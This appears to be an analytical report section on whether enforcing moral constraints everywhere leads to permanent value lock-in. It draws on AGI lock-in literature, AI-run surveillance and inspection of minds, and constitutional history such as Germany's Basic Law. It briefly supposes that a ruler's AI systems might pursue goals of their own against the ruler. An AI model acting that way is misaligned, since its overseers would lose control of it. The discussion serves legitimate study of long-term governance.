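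Whether a constraint that lapses after a violation is still the same constraint depends on whom it was meant to protect. A rule against unprovoked attack doesn't forbid self-defence, so a person who shoots an attacker hasn't suspended it. Bombing a city because its government bombed yours is different, since most of the people killed had no part in the first attack. If the constraint protects each person, as Nozick's does, a government can't forfeit that protection for its citizens, but if it is a bargain between governments, one side's breach may release the other. Two coalition members could hold these different constraints for decades and not discover the difference until someone committed a violation.

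The law on chemical weapons has included both rules that allow retaliation in kind and rules that forbid it. Many states joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol while reserving the right to retaliate with gas, so for them it was only a ban on using gas first. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to use chemical weapons under any circumstances and allows no reservations. Under the older rule, a state that wanted to be able to retaliate had to keep gas shells ready. An agent that would deceive only deceivers would likewise have to remain good at deception, and honest partners might find that agent harder to trust.

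## Whether universal enforcement leads to value lock-in

A coalition with every right to stop slavery could still prevent later generations from undoing a short list of prohibitions, the body that enforces them, or a whole set of values.

| What becomes permanent | What can still change |
|---|---|
| A ban on conquest, slavery and fraud | Almost everything else, including who enforces the ban |
| The enforcer | The rules it enforces |
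| A whole set of values | Only the methods of pursuing them |

The Atlantic slave trade did not come back when Britain lost its command of the seas, so a ban can last after its enforcer loses power. Enforcers can also stay in power while their rules are replaced. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 29 constitutions in the Dominican Republic since 1844, and the country had authoritarian governments for most of that time.

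Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define global value lock-in as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely ever to adopt values outside that set. By this definition, a permanent ban on conquest need not lock in any values, since people could still want to conquer their neighbours. A permanent ban on creating power maximisers does lock in values to some extent, because it is meant to keep one kind of value out of the future.

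### How a short list could grow

Suppose a coalition begins with a single rule against conquest. It can't enforce the rule on a rival as strong as itself, so it stops anyone from becoming that strong. This goes beyond the rule, because many of the rivals it holds back never planned to attack. It also makes the coalition very hard to replace. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution that wanted to stay dominant might have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, building an institution of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space.

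If anyone can manufacture minds, it is dangerous for the coalition to wait until one attacks, so it inspects each new mind before its maker can use it. The inspectors are looking for an intention to conquer, but the same methods also let them detect a wish to abolish inspections.

A coalition that enforces a rule against conquest may soon see opposition to itself as a threat. If the rule depends on the coalition, anything that weakens the coalition, such as a tax strike, a leak about its methods, or a popular campaign for repeal, makes conquest a little more likely. The coalition could widen the rule to cover all of these while sincerely caring only about preventing conquest.

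Finally, the coalition has to replace officials who retire and AI systems that become obsolete, and it will prefer successors that are certain to keep the rule. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks a future dictator could design the population as well. If the government knew its citizens would never rebel, it wouldn't have to watch them.

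The same methods would preserve a mistaken rule equally well, since punishment can stabilise any behaviour. A coalition does not have to take all these steps, though. It could forbid its inspectors to report anything except plans for an attack, leave its critics alone, and let outsiders choose its successors. But each of these limits slightly raises the risk of conquest, so the people most devoted to the rule may want to remove them.

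### Preserving values for millions of years

Rulers who wanted their values to last have had to rely on written texts and human officials. Texts are ambiguous, and officials disobey, grow old and die. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove these weaknesses.

A text can't cover questions that its writers never considered. An institution could instead store a mind and consult it about new cases. This mind could be an emulated human or an AI system that had discussed many hard cases with the founders. Error-correcting codes would protect it from small hardware faults, and copies in many places would protect it from local disasters.

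A perfectly preserved mind still has to learn about the world to act in it, and learning may change what it wants. The institution could restart the original mind for each important decision, give several copies the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. It could also reset its working systems often and have less-informed versions supervise those that had learned more. Suppose each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a case. A majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but voting won't help if they all share a flaw. As a last resort, the institution could stop everyone from investigating the arguments that cause trouble, or halt philosophy and technology altogether.

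The institution would also have to survive its opponents. Finnveden and colleagues assume it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. Loyal AI systems would do every essential job, so nobody could bring the institution down by refusing to work. It could even assign an AI system to watch each person. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each person watched. At the slowest historical trend they cite, a sixfold fall in price each decade, that would drop to about $2,400 a year after twenty years. They suspect much less surveillance would be enough.

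They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it met no aliens. They regard their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid, but are less sure that an institution could make AI systems share its goals and keep those goals from drifting.

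Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be possible and do not predict that anyone will do it. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution that they couldn't later change. People who reflected for long enough might also reach similar conclusions wherever they started, and then an institution could preserve other values only by refusing to reflect. Finnveden and colleagues also do not claim that stability must take great effort, since values might settle without anyone planning it if people stopped ageing and no major inventions remained to be made.

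They don't think stability is always bad. People might want to protect basic rights permanently, or to prevent anyone from ever locking in something worse. An institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection.

### Power that buys more time

A coalition could start without all this technology. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and warns that a world committed only to minimal moral norms could move towards fuller lock-in over time.

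Whether such a government could last indefinitely depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent in each period. If the first period lasts 10 years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, ten periods last 10,230 years, and the government has a 60 per cent chance of surviving them all. It will still lose power eventually. But if the risk also halves with each new period, its chance of surviving never drops below 90 per cent, however many periods follow.

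Some of the mechanisms MacAskill describes don't require a world government. One is a treaty that AI systems enforce indefinitely, much like Assadi's treaty bots. Another is a secure defence in space, which would let whoever claimed a star system first keep it forever.

In the second case nobody imposes a rule on anyone else, yet the early distribution of power becomes permanent. Finnveden and colleagues give a related example in which independent groups spread through space in different directions until global coordination is no longer possible. Refusing to enforce rules on everyone therefore doesn't guarantee an open future, since a world that failed to ban slavery before its people dispersed might never be able to ban it later.

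### Whether anyone would create a dominant institution

No government has come close to lasting a million years. MacAskill's main reason for thinking that one could is that technology could remove the usual causes of change, such as the deaths of rulers. How much difference that would make is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age. MacAskill also compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. The analogy shows only that long instability can come before stability.

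In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object to the assumption of a dominant institution, since no institution in history has had that kind of power. They see no obvious way for one to emerge if liberal democracies develop AGI, because elections, divided powers and individual rights exist to prevent it. Groups that disagree about values could use AI systems to bind themselves to a compromise forever, but it isn't clear why they would want something stronger than the contracts and laws they already have, which can last as long as they choose. A ruler's AI systems might also have goals of their own and come into conflict with the ruler.

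This objection is less reassuring about an enforcement coalition than about the world in general. Finnveden and colleagues consider an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up and that could defend itself. A coalition strong enough to enforce a rule on everyone would be very similar. If democracies would never accept such an institution, they might not accept universal enforcement either, but if they did accept universal enforcement, they would have met the condition that Goldstein and Salib think is missing.

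Goldstein and Salib also doubt that value lock-in would matter much. Markets can satisfy people's preferences even when the people are selfish, so a society whose values never changed could still be prosperous and well governed. They acknowledge that this argument is less convincing if welfare is more than getting what one wants. The argument also depends on whose preferences count, since a slave economy can satisfy its customers while ignoring what the enslaved people want.

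### Too much control and too little

In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith warns that too little control might let competition produce the kind of future Bostrom fears, without consciousness or leisure, while too much might let a ruling body suppress every competitor. He compares the second danger to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He adds that people who argue for more control tend to imagine their favourite version of it and may get an incompetent or totalitarian one instead.

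Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of power maximisers would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, which takes intelligence, and perhaps any intelligent, self-reflective agent is conscious. But he thinks unlimited competition could plausibly end very badly, and that this is reason enough not to simply allow it.

Some control may be necessary for other reasons. Carlsmith mentions agents that want to cause suffering, and technologies that could let almost anyone destroy everything. If the world already inspected every laboratory to prevent engineered plagues, also enforcing a rule against conquest might add little to the danger of tyranny.

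In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing* (2026), written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Nora Ammann proposes coalitions of humans and AI systems as a way to avoid both domination by one actor and the erosion of values by competition. The coalitions would grow by making membership attractive. AI representatives would find and negotiate deals that left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Secure hardware and cryptography would let members check that others were keeping their agreements without learning their secrets. Each coalition would spend some of its gains on defence, so that attacking it became less and less worthwhile.

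Ammann recognises that such deals may favour those who start out richer, but thinks this could be acceptable if everyone's wealth is growing fast. If Alice starts with 2 units, Bob starts with 1, and both double their holdings every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. However, this assumes that both grow at the same rate, which they don't if one has a competitive handicap. Ammann also assumes that AI progress is fairly gradual and that defence has the advantage. Ammann concedes that if attack has the advantage, there may not be much anyone can do.

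MacAskill proposes aiming for a good intermediate state. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes a society that doesn't yet know what the best future is but is well placed to find out, with many options still open and better arguments tending to win. One version is the "long reflection", a period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be. MacAskill adds that these arrangements must be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, so a viatopia would itself need some entrenchment.

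Goldstein and Salib think both ideas sound liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal in practice. They prefer to adapt markets and democracy to new conditions. They imagine communities across space belonging to a hierarchy of federations, with wider federations imposing weaker requirements. The widest might agree on little more than the rules needed for peaceful relations. This resembles a coalition that enforces only a few moral constraints, and it would face the same pressure to add more.

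### Germany's unamendable clauses

The *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the country's constitution since 1949, is a real example of narrow entrenchment. A two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament can amend most of it. But Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, the division of the country into states, or the states' participation in making laws. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state in which all authority comes from the people.

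The drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it. The vote was 444 to 94, well over the required two thirds, but the police had already arrested or driven away the Communist deputies.

The Basic Law leaves most political questions open, and parliament has amended it more than sixty times. Germany has still taken some of the steps described earlier, in mild form. The Constitutional Court may ban parties that try to undermine the democratic order, and it banned a neo-Nazi party in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. A 1968 amendment allowed the state to intercept private communications to protect that order without telling the people affected, and allowed a parliamentary body to review the interceptions instead of the courts. The Constitutional Court upheld the amendment in 1970, although three of the eight judges thought it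 broke the unamendable clauses. In December 2024 parliament wrote the court's basic structure into the constitution, so changing that structure now also requires a two-thirds majority.

Other rules have limited how far these steps go. Judges of the Constitutional Court serve a single twelve-year term and don't choose their successors. In 2017 the court refused to ban a far-right party whose aims it found unconstitutional, because the party had no real prospect of achieving them. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether a new one could drop the protected principles.

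The clauses have lasted 77 years, which is long for a constitution but very short for a rule meant to last forever. Only half of national constitutions survive for more than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton. Their earlier paper counted 792 constitutional systems since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. The risk isn't constant, because many constitutions fail very early, but a constant risk that ended half of them in nineteen years would give each one about a 1 in 84 million chance of lasting five hundred.

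A constitution's rules may survive its replacement. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of constitutional texts and found a correlation of 0.53 between new constitutions and the ones they replaced, compared with 0.98 between amended constitutions and their earlier versions.

In their account, the main threat to a constitution is an ambitious head of government. Brazil's 1934 constitution would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from being re-elected in 1938, so he declared it void in 1937 and wrote another. They find that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend, presumably because a ruler who can change the rules has less reason to overthrow them. An unamendable rule may therefore be fragile if people enforce it. Loyal AI systems might make it much more durable, but they would also prevent the revolutions and collapses that have freed people from many bad constitutions.

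### Safeguards and how they can fail

A coalition could let two thirds of its members amend its list of prohibitions. As Goldstein and Salib say of democracy, voters don't have to know the best policy to see that the present one is going badly. But the outcome depends on who can vote. In 1933 the police kept some German legislators from voting on the Enabling Act, which needed a two-thirds majority. Members that can copy themselves could instead add voters. If 40 out of 100 voters support an amendment and make 80 copies of themselves, they have 120 votes out of 180, which is exactly two thirds. A high threshold also makes mistakes harder to correct, since 34 members who benefit from a bad rule can stop the other 66 from changing it.

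An expiry date would require the rule's supporters to make their case again. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) recounts that Thomas Jefferson thought the dead should not rule the living and proposed that every constitution lapse after nineteen years. The United States Constitution did contain one clause with a time limit, which protected the slave trade from amendment until 1808. Congress banned slave imports from the first day it could.

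That limit worked because it applied to a bad rule. When a good rule has an expiry date, a power maximiser can obey it until then while preparing to break it the next day. Members may also fail to agree on a renewal, as the United States and Russia did with New START. If the enforcer's mandate expires, somebody has to be strong enough to make the enforcer stand down.

A right of exit would let dissenters live by a different rule and show others how it worked. But a dominant institution might refuse, since a colony that left could become a rival. Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably let dissenters go safely once it controlled all the resources within reach, but by then they would have nowhere to go outside its control. As a compromise, dissenters could leave and change everything except the original prohibitions, which an AI nightwatchman would enforce. This would free them from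 the enforcer's other values, but they would still be bound by any mistake in the prohibitions.

Dividing enforcement among several bodies makes it harder to abuse but easier to block. Suppose there are three enforcers, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of violators within a century. If all three must approve any use of force, violators need to control all three to misuse it, which has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, but only one to block it, which has a 27 per cent chance. If any one enforcer can act alone, the risk of misuse is 27 per cent and the risk of blocking is 0.1 per cent. If two must agree, both risks are 2.8 per cent.

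These figures assume that the enforcers fail independently, but three enforcers running the same AI system might all fail together. Even if they used different systems, two of them might combine to expel the third, as in the junta model.

A delay for reflection depends on some body keeping the peace in the meantime, and that body could extend its own power in the way MacAskill describes. It might also get to decide when the debate was over. MacAskill also worries that people will one day be able to give themselves unshakeable faith in a religion or a political party. If enough participants did so, the discussion could continue for centuries without changing anyone's mind.

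### When a permanent rule is better than a revisable one

In this example, which was invented for this report along with its numbers, a constraint is right with probability 0.9. A revision procedure would correct a wrong constraint with probability 0.5 and discard a right one with probability x. A correct outcome is worth 1 and any other is worth 0.

Making the constraint permanent is worth 0.9. Keeping it revisable is worth

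0.9 × (1 − x) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 − 0.9x.

Revisability is therefore better only if x is below 0.05/0.9, or about 5.6 per cent. The limit depends heavily on how likely the constraint is to be right.

| Chance that the constraint is right | Revisability is better if the chance of losing a right constraint is below |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |

The 5.6 per cent limit covers the rule's whole life, so over a thousand years it allows a risk of only about 1 in 17,500 each year. A rule as likely to disappear as a typical constitution would exceed the limit in about nineteen months.

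The example treats the failures as equally bad. If losing a right constraint let a power maximiser take over, and that outcome were worth −9 instead of 0, the limit would fall to 0.56 per cent. If permanently enforcing a wrong constraint were worth −9 instead, the limit would rise to 56 per cent. The calculation is therefore of little use to a coalition that can't tell which failure is worse.

The example also assumes that losses are final. If people later restored half of the right constraints they had lost, the limit would double to 11 per cent. The example further assumes that a permanent rule never fails or grows into something broader, and it leaves out the option of waiting. A coalition can start with a revisable rule and make it permanent after learning more, but it can't make a permanent rule revisable.

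The probability that a rule is right is the hardest number to estimate, because the people who judge it are usually the ones who want to make the rule permanent. In early 1861, two thirds of each house of the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred the federal government from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and less than five years later the country abolished slavery by constitutional amendment.
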